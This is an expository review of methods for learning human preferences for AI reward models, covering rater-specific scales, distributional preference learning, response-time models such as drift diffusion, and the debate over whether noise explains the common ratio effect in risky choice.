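Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises on university admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would slightly rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. A chatbot trained on users' choices between responses would mention the grants less, greatly harming the few who need them. A ranking learned from such choices is guaranteed to match the ranking by average value in special cases, such as when individual departures from the average are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every response. But they prove that no method using only such choices can always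 recover the ranking by average value.

Average value may not be the right target, because it assumes that 10 points for one rater are worth as much as 10 for another, and comparisons can't show that. Prices of the kind Whitfill and Slocum collected could help if a dollar was worth about the same to every rater. Borda counts limit the influence of people with extreme views, which Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge can be an advantage.

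The theorem applies less directly to real reward models. When raters see only two responses to each prompt, the Borda count is the same as the majority vote. A neural network also uses what it learns from one prompt on others, so it can't score each response independently.

### Parameters for each rater

A model can account for differences between raters by giving each her own scale while keeping the values of the responses common to all. This adds only one number per rater, but estimating it takes a lot of data. Suppose the gaps in value are already known and a rater's true scale is 1. Estimating her scale with a standard error of 0.2 takes about 130 comparisons with a gap of 1, or about 57 with the ideal gap of 2.4. That precision would usually distinguish her from a rater whose scale is 2, but not from one whose scale is 1.3. The developer should also assign prompts at random, because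 otherwise a rater who gets harder pairs will look less consistent.

A model that assumes all raters share the same values can also mistake disagreement for noise. Suppose most raters like detail and warmth equally, while one likes detail just as much but dislikes warmth to the same degree. If detail and warmth vary independently and by similar amounts, she will agree with the others about half the time. The model will estimate her scale at zero, as if she clicked at random, even if she always gives the same answer when asked again.

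Giving each rater her own weight for every attribute avoids this mistake but requires even more answers. Fiebig and colleagues note that records of real purchases rarely contain enough choices per person, although efficient experiments can. Hierarchical Bayesian models need fewer answers because they pull each person's estimates towards the group's average. If a weight averages 1.5 across the group with a standard deviation of 0.6, and the estimate from one rater's answers alone is 3.0 with a standard error of 0.6, the model's estimate for her is 2.25. This improves the estimates on average but makes unusual people look more ordinary than they are.

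### Keeping the spread of opinion

Other methods try to record how divided raters are without estimating anything about individuals. Siththaranjan and colleagues' distributional preference learning gives each response a range of possible values instead of one score. In its simplest version, each response has a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and

P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

They tested it on a public dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. The training data didn't show which instruction each rater had followed. The model attributed 53% of the variation in value to the responses themselves when trained on both sets of labels, compared with 89% for the helpfulness labels alone and 77% for the harmlessness labels alone. The lower figure correctly indicated that something was missing from the combined data.

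The team then used prompts written to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful response above a safe one for 25% of these prompts. Another version of their method, which judged each response by the bottom 1% of its range, did so for 13%. The improvement came from using the bottom of the range, because the same model favored the harmful response for 32% of the prompts when it used the average instead. The bottom-1% version was 66% accurate on helpfulness, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

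*Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a reward model's predictions matched how divided people's opinions were. For 150 pairs of responses, three people estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each response. The correlation between their estimates and the model's predictions was 0.80 for prompts with a single correct answer, but 0.57 for prompts with several. The researchers then had a language model judge each training pair ten times, and trained the reward model to leave a wider gap between the two responses' scores when those judgements agreed. The correlation rose to 0.63 for prompts with several correct answers and barely changed for the others. This is weak evidence about real disagreement, because the test relied on three people's guesses about others' opinions and the training relied on a language model's judgements.

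A wide range of values in distributional preference learning can mean that raters disagree or that each of them is unsure. A developer can check which it is if she records who gave each label and under what instructions. With the helpfulness and harmlessness labels, this record would also let her train a separate model for each and decide how to weight them.

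## Using response times to infer preferences

A rater who is torn between two answers about a boiler usually takes longer to choose than one with a clear favourite. Rating software can easily record that time. It could help a developer distinguish a real preference from noise skewed towards one answer, and a rater who sees little difference between the answers from one who is careless.

### Close decisions take longer

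The chronometric function relates the difference between two options to the time people take to choose. In 1967, Robert Moyer and Thomas Landauer found that people are slower to pick the larger of two numbers when the numbers are close together. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite the same pattern for favourite colours, gambles, and choices between sooner and later payments. Oddly, this means people spend the most time on the choices that matter least, since picking the worse of two nearly equal options makes little difference. The usual explanation is that people have to work out which option they value more, which takes longer when the values are close.

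The drift-diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff published in 1978, puts this explanation into mathematical form. Evidence for one option over the other starts at zero and wanders up and down. After a time τ,

evidence = vτ + random noise

The person chooses x when the evidence reaches +a, and y when it reaches −a. The model has three parameters:

- The drift, v, is the gap in value between x and y. A larger gap carries the evidence to a boundary sooner.
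- The boundary, a, is the amount of evidence the person needs before choosing. Cautious people have a high boundary, which makes their choices slower but more consistent.
- The non-decision time covers everything else, such as reading the options and pressing the key.

*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) gives the resulting formulas:

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2av))

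average decision time = (a/v) × tanh(av)

The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 in an S shape. If the two options are equally good, the average decision time is a².

The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model with a gap of 2av. A developer who ignores response times can therefore estimate only the product of a and v, and so can't separate scale from taste. Suppose one rater has a drift of 1 and a boundary of 1, and another has a drift of 0.5 and a boundary of 2. Both choose x 88% of the time, but the first takes 0.76 units of time on average and the second takes 3.05. From these times, the developer can infer that the second rater perceives half as large a difference between the options and needs twice as much evidence before choosing.

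The model sets the amount of random noise to 1 for everybody, so it can't distinguish a rater from one whose noise, drift and boundary are all twice as large. Both would produce the same pattern of choices and response times. Response times therefore measure how much a rater values an answer relative to her own noise.

The table uses a boundary of 1. Its last column shows how many choices without response times would give a developer as much information about the gap as one choice with its response time, if the developer knows the boundary and the non-decision time.

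| Gap in log-odds | Chance of choosing x | Average decision time | Choices without times that equal one with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.92 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.76 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.48 | 6.8 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.33 | 34 |

Response times add a lot of information when one option is clearly better, but almost none when the options are close. A rater picks the better answer nearly every time whether the gap in value is 4 or 6, so her choices hardly distinguish the two gaps, but her decision time keeps falling as the gap grows.

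### A test that allows any shape of noise

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues showed how to infer preferences from response times without assuming the drift-diffusion model. They assume that the difference in value a person sees between two options varies from one choice to the next. She picks the option she values more at that moment, and a larger difference always means a faster choice. She prefers the option she values more on average.

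Let p be the share of occasions on which she chooses x. Let F_x(t) be the share of her x choices that she makes within time t, and F_y(t) the same for y. Their theorem is that the data reveal a preference for x if

p F_x(t) − (1 − p) F_y(t) ≥ 0 for every t

In other words, x must never be behind when we count only the choices made within some time limit, whatever the limit.

To prove this, suppose a gap of size d leads to a choice in exactly t seconds. The x choices made within t seconds are the occasions when the gap favoured x by at least d, and the same goes for y. So the condition means that, for every d, gaps of at least d favour x at least as often as they favour y. Adding this up over all sizes gives the average gap, which therefore can't favour y. The proof doesn't depend on the time that goes with each gap, so researchers don't need to know the shape of the chronometric function.

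In the earlier example of lopsided noise, the gap favoured the short answer x by 1 on 60% of occasions and the thorough answer y by 4 on the other 40%, so y was better on average. If she takes 20 seconds to choose when the gap is 1 and 5 seconds when it is 4, then within ten seconds she has made all of her y choices and none of her x choices. At ten seconds, the left side of the condition is therefore 0.6 × 0 − 0.4 × 1 = −0.4. The condition fails, so the theorem doesn't support the false conclusion that x is better on average, which a Bradley–Terry model would reach.

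The theorem also can't show that she prefers y, although she does. The data would have to show y ahead at every time limit, including one long enough to count every choice, and she chose y only 40% of the time. For the same reason, the theorem can never reveal a preference for the option that a person chooses less often. When its condition fails, the theorem doesn't establish which option she prefers, however many times she answers.

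If the rater had taken equally long over both kinds of choice, the condition would have held and revealed a preference for x. It would also have held if the y choices had been somewhat faster, because with a 60% majority for x, the share of y choices made by any given time can be up to 1.5 times the share of x choices made by then.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that the preferred option always passes the test if the noise is symmetric or if a standard drift-diffusion model produced the data. For a developer who already accepts the Bradley–Terry model, the test's only drawback is therefore the need to collect enough answers.

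If the noise is symmetric, response times can also rank two options that the person has never compared. Suppose a rater picks answer z over x 80% of the time, and z over y 60% of the time. Under symmetry, the gap between how much she values z and the other answer is more than twice its average as often as it is below zero. For z and x, that is 20% of the time. Larger gaps produce faster choices, so these cases are the fastest quarter of her z choices (20% out of 80%). For z and y, they are the fastest two-thirds (40% out of 60%). Suppose the slowest choice in that fastest quarter took 12 seconds, and the slowest in that fastest two-thirds took 9. The shorter time implies a larger gap, so z's average lead over y is larger than its average lead over x. She therefore prefers x to y, although x lost to z more often.

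### When a fast choice is a careless one

The theorem allows any shape of noise, but it relies heavily on the assumption that fast choices mean large gaps. Suppose a rater usually skims, and picks the short answer within five seconds because she has read only a few lines of the other one. When she reads both properly, she takes a minute and picks the thorough answer. The short answer is then ahead at every time limit, and the test would classify it as her preference. A rater who clicks on the left whenever she is impatient could cause the same error. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues acknowledge that impulsive tendencies complicate the link between errors and speed.

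The test also needs many answers from one person to the same question. Suppose a rater picks x 60% of the time and takes equally long over both answers. Confirming that she picks x more than half the time would take about 100 repetitions, and confirming that the same is true of the fastest tenth of her choices would take about 1,000. If she picked x 90% of the time, about 60 repetitions would be enough to check the fastest tenth, but when choices are that lopsided, her preference is seldom in much doubt even without response times.

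A developer could instead ask many raters once each and treat their answers as draws from one distribution. This would measure the group's average preference, and it would require raters with equally strong preferences to take equally long to answer. If fast readers tended to like short answers, the developer could mistake their reading speed for a strong preference.

### Reward learning from simulated times

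Machine learning researchers mostly assume the drift-diffusion model, which lets them combine answers to different questions. If we count a choice of x as +1 and a choice of y as −1, the formulas above imply

average choice / average decision time = v / a

If choosing x counts as 1 and choosing the alternative counts as −1, a rater who chooses x nine times out of ten has an average choice of 0.8. The ratio of her average choice to her average response time is 0.4 if she takes 2 seconds on average, and 0.2 if she takes 4.

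*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* uses this ratio to learn how much a person values each feature of an option. Its example is an online shop whose customers skip nearly every product it recommends. Their choices are almost all the same, but a quick skip suggests stronger dislike than a slow one. The researchers took three published datasets of choices and response times, fitted the drift-diffusion model to each participant, and simulated new answers from the fitted models. With the same total answering time, the method that used response times picked the wrong option as the person's favourite less often than methods that used only choices. It did about as well when it didn't know the non-decision time. Because the model generated the answers, this test could not show what happens when people don't behave as the model assumes.

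Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, extended the idea to neural networks. Their method needs a prediction of the average response time for each pair, and errors in that prediction could distort the learned reward. To reduce this risk, their training rule starts from rough estimates of the rewards and times, then uses the difference between each observed and predicted time as a correction. Small errors in the predicted times then have a much smaller effect on the learned reward.

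In one simulation with 2,000 comparisons, adding response times to choices reduced the squared error in the learned rewards from 13.1 to 9.3 when the boundary was low, and from 20.2 to 10.1 when it was high. Decisions based on the learned rewards also improved, but by less (15% and 18%). A simpler rule without the correction did almost as well on decisions, so most of the practical benefit seems to have come from using the times rather than from the correction. Sawarni and colleagues also used a public dataset of AI-generated images, but a scoring model supplied the preferences and the drift-diffusion model generated the choices and times.

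### Real times for food and money

Two other studies used response times that researchers had recorded from people. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, trained a model to predict a new person's choices from a few examples, without retraining. They tested it on 42 people who chose between two pairs of foods, knowing they would get one food at random from the pair they chose. For people unlike those in the training data, including response times raised accuracy from 58.1% to 60.5% with four examples, and from 63.1% to 70.5% with sixteen. In a simulation, response times improved accuracy on unfamiliar preferences but slightly reduced it on familiar ones.

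In *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025) reanalysed an experiment in which people chose between a smaller payment today and a larger one later. They fitted a drift-diffusion model to 100 choices from each person, then used it to predict 40 more. The predictions were wrong 6% of the time on average. Including response times made them more accurate than those of a model based on choices alone, and also raised the estimates of people's patience.

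These results are better evidence than simulations, because real people may not behave as the drift-diffusion model assumes. But the options were foods and sums of money, which a participant can take in at a glance.

### Average preferences from anonymous raters

Response times could also help when a developer pools raters with different tastes. Suppose 60% of raters favour the short boiler answer by a drift of 1, and 40% favour the thorough one by a drift of 3. With a boundary of 1, raters choose the short answer in 53% of comparisons, although the average drift is 0.6 towards the thorough one. The raters who favour the thorough answer take less than half as long to choose, and a developer could use that difference even if each rater answered only once and anonymously.

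Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, derive a weight for each choice from its response time, so that the weighted average of the choices equals the average drift. With a boundary of 1, a choice made at time 0.25 has a weight of 3.0, one at 0.5 has 1.0, one at 1 has 0.16 and one at 2 has 0.004. They prove that this works for any mix of preferences, as long as everyone follows the drift-diffusion model with the same boundary. The method can also estimate that boundary from the response times.

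They tested it on 13,793 choices by 98 people from the same payment experiment. First they estimated each person's preferences separately and averaged the results. Then they hid who had made each choice and tried to recover that average from samples of up to 5,000 choices. They measured success by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of weights have the same proportions. The method that used response times reached about 0.998, compared with 0.993 to 0.994 for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. The improvement is consistent with the theory, but the Bradley–Terry model was already close, and the test involved only two weights, one for the amount of money and one for the delay.

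Raters of AI outputs are unlikely to all have the same boundary. Echenique and colleagues show that if boundaries differ, their estimate settles on the lowest one in the group. Suppose it settles on 1, and a more cautious rater with a boundary of 2 makes a choice at time 2. Her choice should count as 0.50 but counts as 0.004, so it has almost no effect on the result. Echenique and colleagues suggest estimating a separate boundary for each observable group, such as people who used the same interface or did the same kind of task. This helps only if caution varies little within each group.

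Averaging drift rates across raters gives more weight to those whose evidence is less noisy, even if all raters have the same boundaries. Pooling their choices has a similar effect. A developer might want this when raters are judging accuracy, but it is harder to justify when they are expressing tastes.

### Raters reading AI-written text

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, tested real response times from people comparing AI-written text. Their method assumes only that a rater's faster choices tend to reflect stronger preferences. It ranks comparisons from the same rater by speed, then trains the reward model to put a larger gap between the two options' scores when the choice was faster. Because it never compares one rater's times with another's, differences in raters' overall speed don't affect the rankings. With simulated times, it needed 61–83% as much data as a Bradley–Terry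 model to reach the same accuracy.

For the real test, the researchers used MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 workers compared responses to 5,323 prompts. The researchers ranked each worker's comparisons only against others of similar length. The times did not help, and they concluded that response time was not a useful sign of preference strength in this dataset. They suggest this may be because other tasks lengthened the recorded times, since each worker also recorded how strong the preference was, judged several specific qualities and justified the answers.

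The same method did better when Kaufmann and colleagues ranked comparisons by how far four workers agreed, rather than by response time. The reward model then gained 3.0 percentage points on RewardBench 2, a separate test of reward models. Ranking by workers' stated preference strength gained only 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. The method can therefore use a good signal, but its failure with response times does not prove that the times contained no information, since even stated strength barely helped.

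This negative result is the most direct evidence about raters of AI text, and it counts for more here than the successes with simulated raters. It isn't conclusive, because it comes from one dataset with a complicated task.

### Reading, breaks and being timed

Reading takes up most of a rater's time when the options are long texts. Suppose she takes 4 seconds on average to decide between two equally good answers, and 1.9 seconds when she would pick the better one 98% of the time. If reading the answers takes her about 40 seconds, give or take 10, a developer would need roughly 200 comparisons of each kind to detect the difference in her average times.

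The length of the answers can also bias the results. An extra 200 words might take a rater nearly a minute to read, so a clear preference between two long answers could look weaker than a slight preference between two short ones. Echenique and colleagues can correct for a fixed delay, but they leave delays that vary between comparisons as an open problem. For long AI responses, they suggest adding a feature for the effect of length to the model of value. That seems unlikely to be enough, because such a feature makes one answer more likely to be chosen, whereas a long text slows the rater down whichever answer she picks.

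A developer could try to separate reading from deciding by having the rater press a key when she finishes reading. But she may decide before she finishes, and her time after the key press would then show little about how hard the choice was. Using only short answers of equal length would avoid much of the problem, but would leave out many of the comparisons developers care about.

Breaks affect some methods more than others. If a rater spends 30 seconds on each of 19 comparisons and leaves for ten minutes during the twentieth, her average time nearly doubles, and the ratio of average choice to average time nearly halves. Ranking her comparisons by speed misplaces only the twentieth. The weights for anonymous raters give a very slow choice almost no influence, but they are highly sensitive to very fast choices, including those of raters who click without reading.

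Raters may also change their pace if they know someone is timing them. Some may decide on less evidence to avoid looking slow, while others may wait before clicking to look careful. Raters who learn that faster choices count for more can exaggerate a preference by rushing. With the weights above, halving the time from 1 to 0.5 would make a choice count more than six times as much. Paying raters per comparison gives them a reason to rush even if nobody uses the times.

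Developers can check whether response times are worth using by repeating questions. If speed reflects strength of preference, raters should more often repeat the choices they made quickly. A developer could repeat 200 pairs a few days later and compare how often raters gave the same answer in the faster and slower halves of each rater's first answers, matching the halves for length. If raters gave the same answer to 76% of the fast pairs and 60% of the slow ones, the difference would be about two and a half times its standard error. A rater who always clicks on the left would also be fast and consistent, so the two answers in a pair should swap sides for half of the repeats.

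## Testing whether noise alone could produce a pattern of choices

Noise can sometimes produce the puzzling patterns of choices that researchers often attribute to an unusual preference or a bias. Economists have argued for decades about whether it explains the common ratio effect, one of the best-known findings about risky choice. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, argued that existing experiments on the effect provide little evidence about what people prefer. Others have since replied with new data and tests.

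### How noise can imitate a paradox

An experiment in Zurich included these two questions, with prizes in Swiss francs:

- Would you rather have 16 for certain or an 80% chance of 21?
- Would you rather have a 25% chance of 16 or a 20% chance of 21?

The second question is the same as the first, except that both chances are divided by four. Many people take the sure 16 in the first and the 20% chance of 21 in the second. The economist Maurice Allais proposed problems of this kind in 1953, and the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky made them famous in 1979. In their version, 80% of participants took the sure amount, but 65% took the riskier option when the chances were reduced.

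Expected utility theory rules out this switch. Under the theory, a lottery's value is the sum of each prize's utility times its probability. If winning nothing has a utility of zero, someone who prefers the sure 16 must have u(16) > 0.8 × u(21). Dividing both sides by four gives 0.25 × u(16) > 0.2 × u(21), so they must also prefer the 25% chance of 16.

Dividing both probabilities of winning by four keeps the options in the same order but cuts the difference in their value to a quarter. If the noise stays the same, people make more errors on the second question. Suppose the log-odds of choosing the safer option fall from 2 to 0.5, so that 88% of people choose it in the first question and 62% in the second. If the two answers are independent, 0.88 × 0.38 = 33% of people switch from safe to risky, and 0.12 × 0.62 = 7% switch from risky to safe. The well-known switch from safe to risky is then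 more than four times as common as the reverse, even though nobody's underlying preference changes between the questions.

The same noise can produce the reverse pattern. If the sure amount were low enough that everyone preferred the gamble, with log-odds of 2 of choosing it, 33% would switch from risky to safe and 7% from safe to risky. The experimenter's choice of prizes can therefore determine which effect appears.

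Noise of this kind pulls a person's choices towards an even split but never past it, so it can't explain why one person would usually choose the safe option in the first question and the risky one in the second. But the majority choice in a group can still change. McGranaghan and colleagues (2022), in the appendix to an earlier draft, describe a population in which two-thirds prefer the safe options and one-third prefer the risky ones. If those who prefer the safe options always choose them in the first question but toss a coin in the second, and the rest always choose the risky options, the safe option's share falls from 67% to 33%.

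### Three models of error

Whether noise can explain the effect depends on how people make errors. One model assumes that a person has a fixed chance of giving the wrong answer, however easy the question is. Another assumes that a random error is added to the difference in value between the options, and that the typical size of this error is the same for every question. A third assumes that a person's attitude to risk varies from moment to moment, but that she always chooses the option with the highest expected utility given her attitude at the time.

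In the table, people choose the safer option 88% of the time in the first question under each model, and a person's two answers are independent. In the model of slips, everyone truly prefers the safer option.

| Model | Safer option's share after chances shrink | Switch from safe to risky | Switch from risky to safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional slips | 88% | 10% | 10% |
| Constant noise | 62% | 33% | 7% |
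| Varying preferences | 88% | 10% | 10% |

Only constant noise imitates the common ratio effect. The other two models predict equal switching in both directions, so if either were correct, a clear imbalance would be evidence against expected utility theory.

Researchers can distinguish slips from varying preferences by offering a dominated option, which is worse whatever a person's attitude to risk. For example, a person whose preferences vary would never choose a 20% chance of 16 over a 25% chance of 16, but a person who slips would choose the 20% chance 12% of the time. Under constant noise, she might choose it even more often, because the two lotteries are nearly equal in value. Butler, Isoni and Loomes (2012), in *Testing the 'standard' model of stochastic choice under risk*, note that experiments find far fewer choices of dominated options than constant noise predicts.

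They also ran a more direct test with 138 participants. Each person compared a safe bet (a 90% or 65% chance of £10) and a long shot (a 25% chance of £40) with the same alternatives, and made each choice at least three times. If a bet's value is very noisy, people's choices should change only gradually as the alternative improves. The long shot seemed noisier when the alternatives were sure amounts from £4 to £10, but the safe bet seemed noisier when they were chances of winning £60. If each bet carried its own fixed amount of noise, the same bet should have seemed noisier in both cases. Varying preferences can explain the reversal, because a change in someone's attitude to risk matters more when the two options differ more in risk.

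In *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) object to constant noise on principle. If a person's valuation of each lottery includes a separate error, the values she acts on almost never obey expected utility theory, so Echenique and Tserenjigmid doubt that she should count as following it. They think the more natural way to add noise to the theory is to let her preferences vary.

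That model doesn't fit all the evidence either. Varying preferences alone would affect both questions equally, but McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, report that noise affected choices more after the chances had shrunk, as in their earlier experiment. In a related comparison, the noise did not follow the constant-noise model. Relying on just one of these models is therefore risky.

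### Asking for amounts instead of choices

In the 2024 experiment, McGranaghan and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by asking 900 people online to state the amounts at which they would be indifferent. With the Zurich lotteries, a participant would first state what sure amount is as good to her as an 80% chance of 21. She would then state what prize would make a 25% chance of winning it as good as a 20% chance of 21. Under expected utility theory, the two amounts are the same. Someone with a common ratio preference would name a higher amount in the second question, because the riskier lottery has become relatively more attractive to her.

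Noise may scatter the second set of answers more widely, but it need not raise them. The team found that participants did not systematically name higher amounts. The results varied with the lotteries. The chance of the larger prize ranged from 10% to 90%, and the team reduced both chances to 20%, 40% or 60% of their original size. The same participants also made ordinary choices, and the team showed that noise could produce the common ratio effect among people whose stated amounts gave no sign of the preference.

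The safest version of their test counts how many people name a higher amount in the second question and how many name a lower one. It requires the errors in the two answers to be jointly symmetric. For example, if the true amount is 15, answers of 14 and then 17 must be as likely as answers of 16 and then 13.

Comparing average answers is riskier. Suppose someone's utility for an amount of money is its square root, a lottery is worth 4 units of utility to her (the same as 16 francs), and noise adds or subtracts half a unit. In the first question she names 12.25 or 20.25 francs, which average 16.25. The second question divides the chances by four, which makes the same noise count four times as much, so she names 4 or 36 francs, which average 20. The averages suggest a common ratio preference that she doesn't have, although her second answer is higher only half the time. This distortion makes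 the effect easier to find, so it can't explain why McGranaghan and colleagues didn't find it.

Noise can make one answer higher more often than the other even when each answer, taken separately, is distributed symmetrically. Suppose a person's two answers are equally likely to be 14 and 15, 15 and 16, or 16 and 14. Each question gets answers of 14, 15 and 16 equally often, yet the second answer is higher two-thirds of the time. Echenique and Tserenjigmid prove that if errors can be correlated in any way, expected utility theory is compatible with any result on this test. The test can also fail when people misjudge probabilities by varying amounts. These are reasons for caution, but they don't show that participants' errors had the particular distribution needed to hide a real effect.

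### Eleven answers to each question

Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues replied in a 2024 working paper, *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*. They agreed that earlier experiments couldn't rule out noise, but returned to studying choices and applied their response-time test. The test assumes that people choose faster when the gap in value is larger, but it doesn't assume that errors are symmetric.

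In the experiment, 115 students in Zurich chose one lottery from each of 18 pairs, and saw each pair 11 times. At least two other choices came between repetitions of a pair, the lotteries switched sides, and one of each student's 198 choices counted for real money. On the 12 pairs used to test for paradoxes, students gave the same answer all 11 times in only 42% of cases. Every student was inconsistent at least once.

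The response-time condition nevertheless revealed a preference in 89% of cases. The table covers participants whose preferences it revealed in both versions of a question.

| First question | Both chances divided by | Prefer the gamble at first | Prefer the riskier option after chances shrink |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 for certain or an 80% chance of 21 | 4 | 9% | 61% |
| 19 for certain or a 72% chance of 27 | 4 | 12% | 65% |
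| 11 for certain or an 85% chance of 14 | 5 | 14% | 52% |

The effect is large in all three rows. The experiment also tested the common consequence effect, a related paradox in which both options lose an identical chance of a prize. That effect appeared in two of three cases.

The method discards some apparent switches. One participant preferred the sure 16 in the first question, then chose the 20% chance of 21 in 6 of 11 repetitions of the second. Counting majorities would classify this as a common ratio effect, but Alós-Ferrer and colleagues didn't count it because the response times didn't reveal a preference in the second question.

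Eleven answers is still a small sample, and the researchers checked the condition on each participant's observed answers without allowing for sampling error. In the earlier constant-noise example, someone who prefers the safer option with log-odds of 0.5 would pick the riskier one at least 6 times out of 11 about 20% of the time, well below the 52–65% in the table. Noise could produce results close to the table's figures only if most participants had been choosing almost at random on the second question.

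A stronger objection is that people may choose a certain amount quickly because it is easier to read than a lottery, even if they don't strongly prefer it. Quick choices would then not indicate a large gap in value, and the test could overstate the preference for the sure amount. But this would not explain why more than half of participants favoured the riskier option in all three scaled-down questions, where no option was certain.

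Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also question whether errors in stated amounts are symmetric. If errors in choices were symmetric, the response-time condition would always hold, but it failed in about 10% of cases here and in 39% in one of their earlier applications. With so few answers per question, some failures would occur by chance. Errors in choices may also differ from errors in stated amounts, as suggested by the old finding that people sometimes choose one bet but put a higher price on the other.

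### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of lotteries. The Zurich experiment reduced the chances of winning to 20–25% of their original size, as the classic demonstrations did. McGranaghan and colleagues' 2026 study asked 2,102 people to state amounts across 20 combinations of chances. It found a common ratio preference near the classic lotteries, where both chances fell to between 10% and 30% of their original size, but not where they fell only to 50% or 80%.

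Participants' choices led to the same conclusions because the team had planned for noise. They used pilot data to pick prizes that would make the safer option more popular in about half of the questions and the riskier one more popular in the rest. That way, noise would exaggerate the effect in some questions and hide it in others, and these distortions would roughly cancel.

Echenique and Tserenjigmid propose a simpler test based on whether the majority choice switches. Among 143 earlier experiments, 41% show a common ratio effect by this standard and 7% show its reverse. In the 2024 data, 10% show the effect and 10% show its reverse. They point out that even people with the preferences that produce this effect will switch only if the two options are close enough in value. With one set of such preferences, only 383 of 3,645 combinations of prizes and chances would produce a switch.

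The majority test works under all three error models when everyone has the same preferences, but it can mislead for mixed groups such as the two-thirds and one-third above. Echenique and Tserenjigmid reply that an account allowing for every such possibility is almost impossible to reject. They simulated 10,000 experiments with people who truly had paradoxical preferences. They could reject that account in 3 of them, while the majority test detected the paradox in 9,727. However, the simulated people all had the same preferences, so the simulations didn't test mixed groups. Repeating questions for each person, as in Zurich, deals with that problem more directly.

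McGranaghan and colleagues showed that a difference in choice frequencies doesn't establish a common ratio preference, and that the preference is not general. The Zurich data are good evidence that many people do have it for the classic lotteries, and the 2026 study supports this with a different method. Researchers at the California Institute of Technology registered another experiment, *Expanding Common-Ratio and Common-Consequence Comparisons*, in March 2026, which may provide more evidence.

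### Simulating raters who have no bias

Developers can make the same mistake about raters. Suppose a developer finds that raters often pick the longer of two answers even when it is worse, mainly when the answers are close in quality. She might conclude that raters fall back on length when they can't judge quality. Before naming a bias, she should work out what noise alone would produce:

1. Describe raters who lack the bias. Here, length itself has no effect on their choices.
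2. Estimate their noise from repeated questions and from pairs of equal length, and check whether errors become rarer as the gap in quality grows.
3. Simulate the whole study many times with that noise and the same mix of pairs.
4. Compare the real result with the range of simulated ones.
5. Add the suspected bias to the simulation and check that the study would have detected it.

Suppose the longer answer is better by 2 on the Bradley–Terry scale in half of the pairs, and the shorter one is better by 0.5 in the other half. Raters with no preference for length would wrongly pick the shorter answer in 12% of the first group and the longer answer in 38% of the second. About three-quarters of all mistakes would favour the longer answer, because the comparisons in the second group are closer. Overall, raters would pick the longer answer 63% of the time. In a study of 1,000 comparisons, most simulations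 would give a figure between 60% and 66%, so an observed 63% would be no evidence of bias, but noise alone could not easily explain 72%.

The second step matters because the conclusion depends on the error model. If raters instead erred on 10% of pairs regardless of difficulty, they would pick the longer answer only 50% of the time, and an observed 63% would suggest a real bias. Pairs of equally long answers can show which model is closer to the truth. If errors on these pairs become rarer as the gap in quality grows, that is evidence against a fixed error rate.

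In a better design, the developer could keep the gap the same size, comparing pairs where the longer answer is better by 0.5 with pairs where it is worse by 0.5. If noise alone caused errors, raters would be correct 62% of the time in both groups. If they also favored longer answers by 0.5, they would be correct 73% of the time when the longer answer is better and 50% when it is worse. About 70 comparisons of each kind would give her an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

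Even if raters like length, they may not like it more in close comparisons. Suppose length always adds 0.5 to an answer's value. Raters then pick the longer answer 62% of the time when the two are otherwise equal, but only 52% of the time when the two otherwise differ in value by 3 and the longer one is otherwise better in half the pairs. The effect of a constant bias towards the left-hand answer would shrink in the same way. To claim that raters rely on length more when quality is hard to judge, the developer would need to show that length's effect on the log-odds grows, not just its effect on the percentages.

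A developer can test whether noise alone explains a rater's choices, without knowing the exact amount of noise, by repeating questions with that rater. The developer first checks that the rater usually prefers a clean answer to one with a planted error when both are the same length, then adds the same filler to the flawed answer and repeats the comparison on several days. If the rater now usually picks the flawed answer, symmetric noise can't be the reason, because it could bring the rater's choices close to an even split but not reverse them.

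## When there may be no settled preference to find

If we call a rater biased because she picks a flawed answer after someone pads it, we assume that she has a preference and that the padding distorted it. She may not have one. Suppose she picks the short boiler answer about half the time over several weeks. At least four explanations fit that record.

| Account | What the rater is doing | Evidence that would favour it |
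|---|---|---|
| Error around a stable preference | She ranks the two answers and sometimes misreports the ranking | Errors become rarer as the options move apart, and the same answer wins under every version of the question |
| Constructed preference | She works out a ranking when asked, from whatever comes to mind | An irrelevant cue changes her first answer, and later answers follow the first |
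| Non-attitude | She has no view and answers because someone asked | Her answers stay random however often she repeats them, and she takes a "no opinion" option |
| Deliberate randomisation | She wants to give a mixture of answers | She varies her answers even when she knows that a question is repeating |

Different accounts can hold for the same rater, who may have firm views on boilers and none on poems.

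### Answers that depend on the method

In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic (1995) argues that people often work out what they prefer while they are answering. He illustrates this with a joke about three baseball umpires. One calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. Slovic thinks the third umpire best fits the research on preferences.

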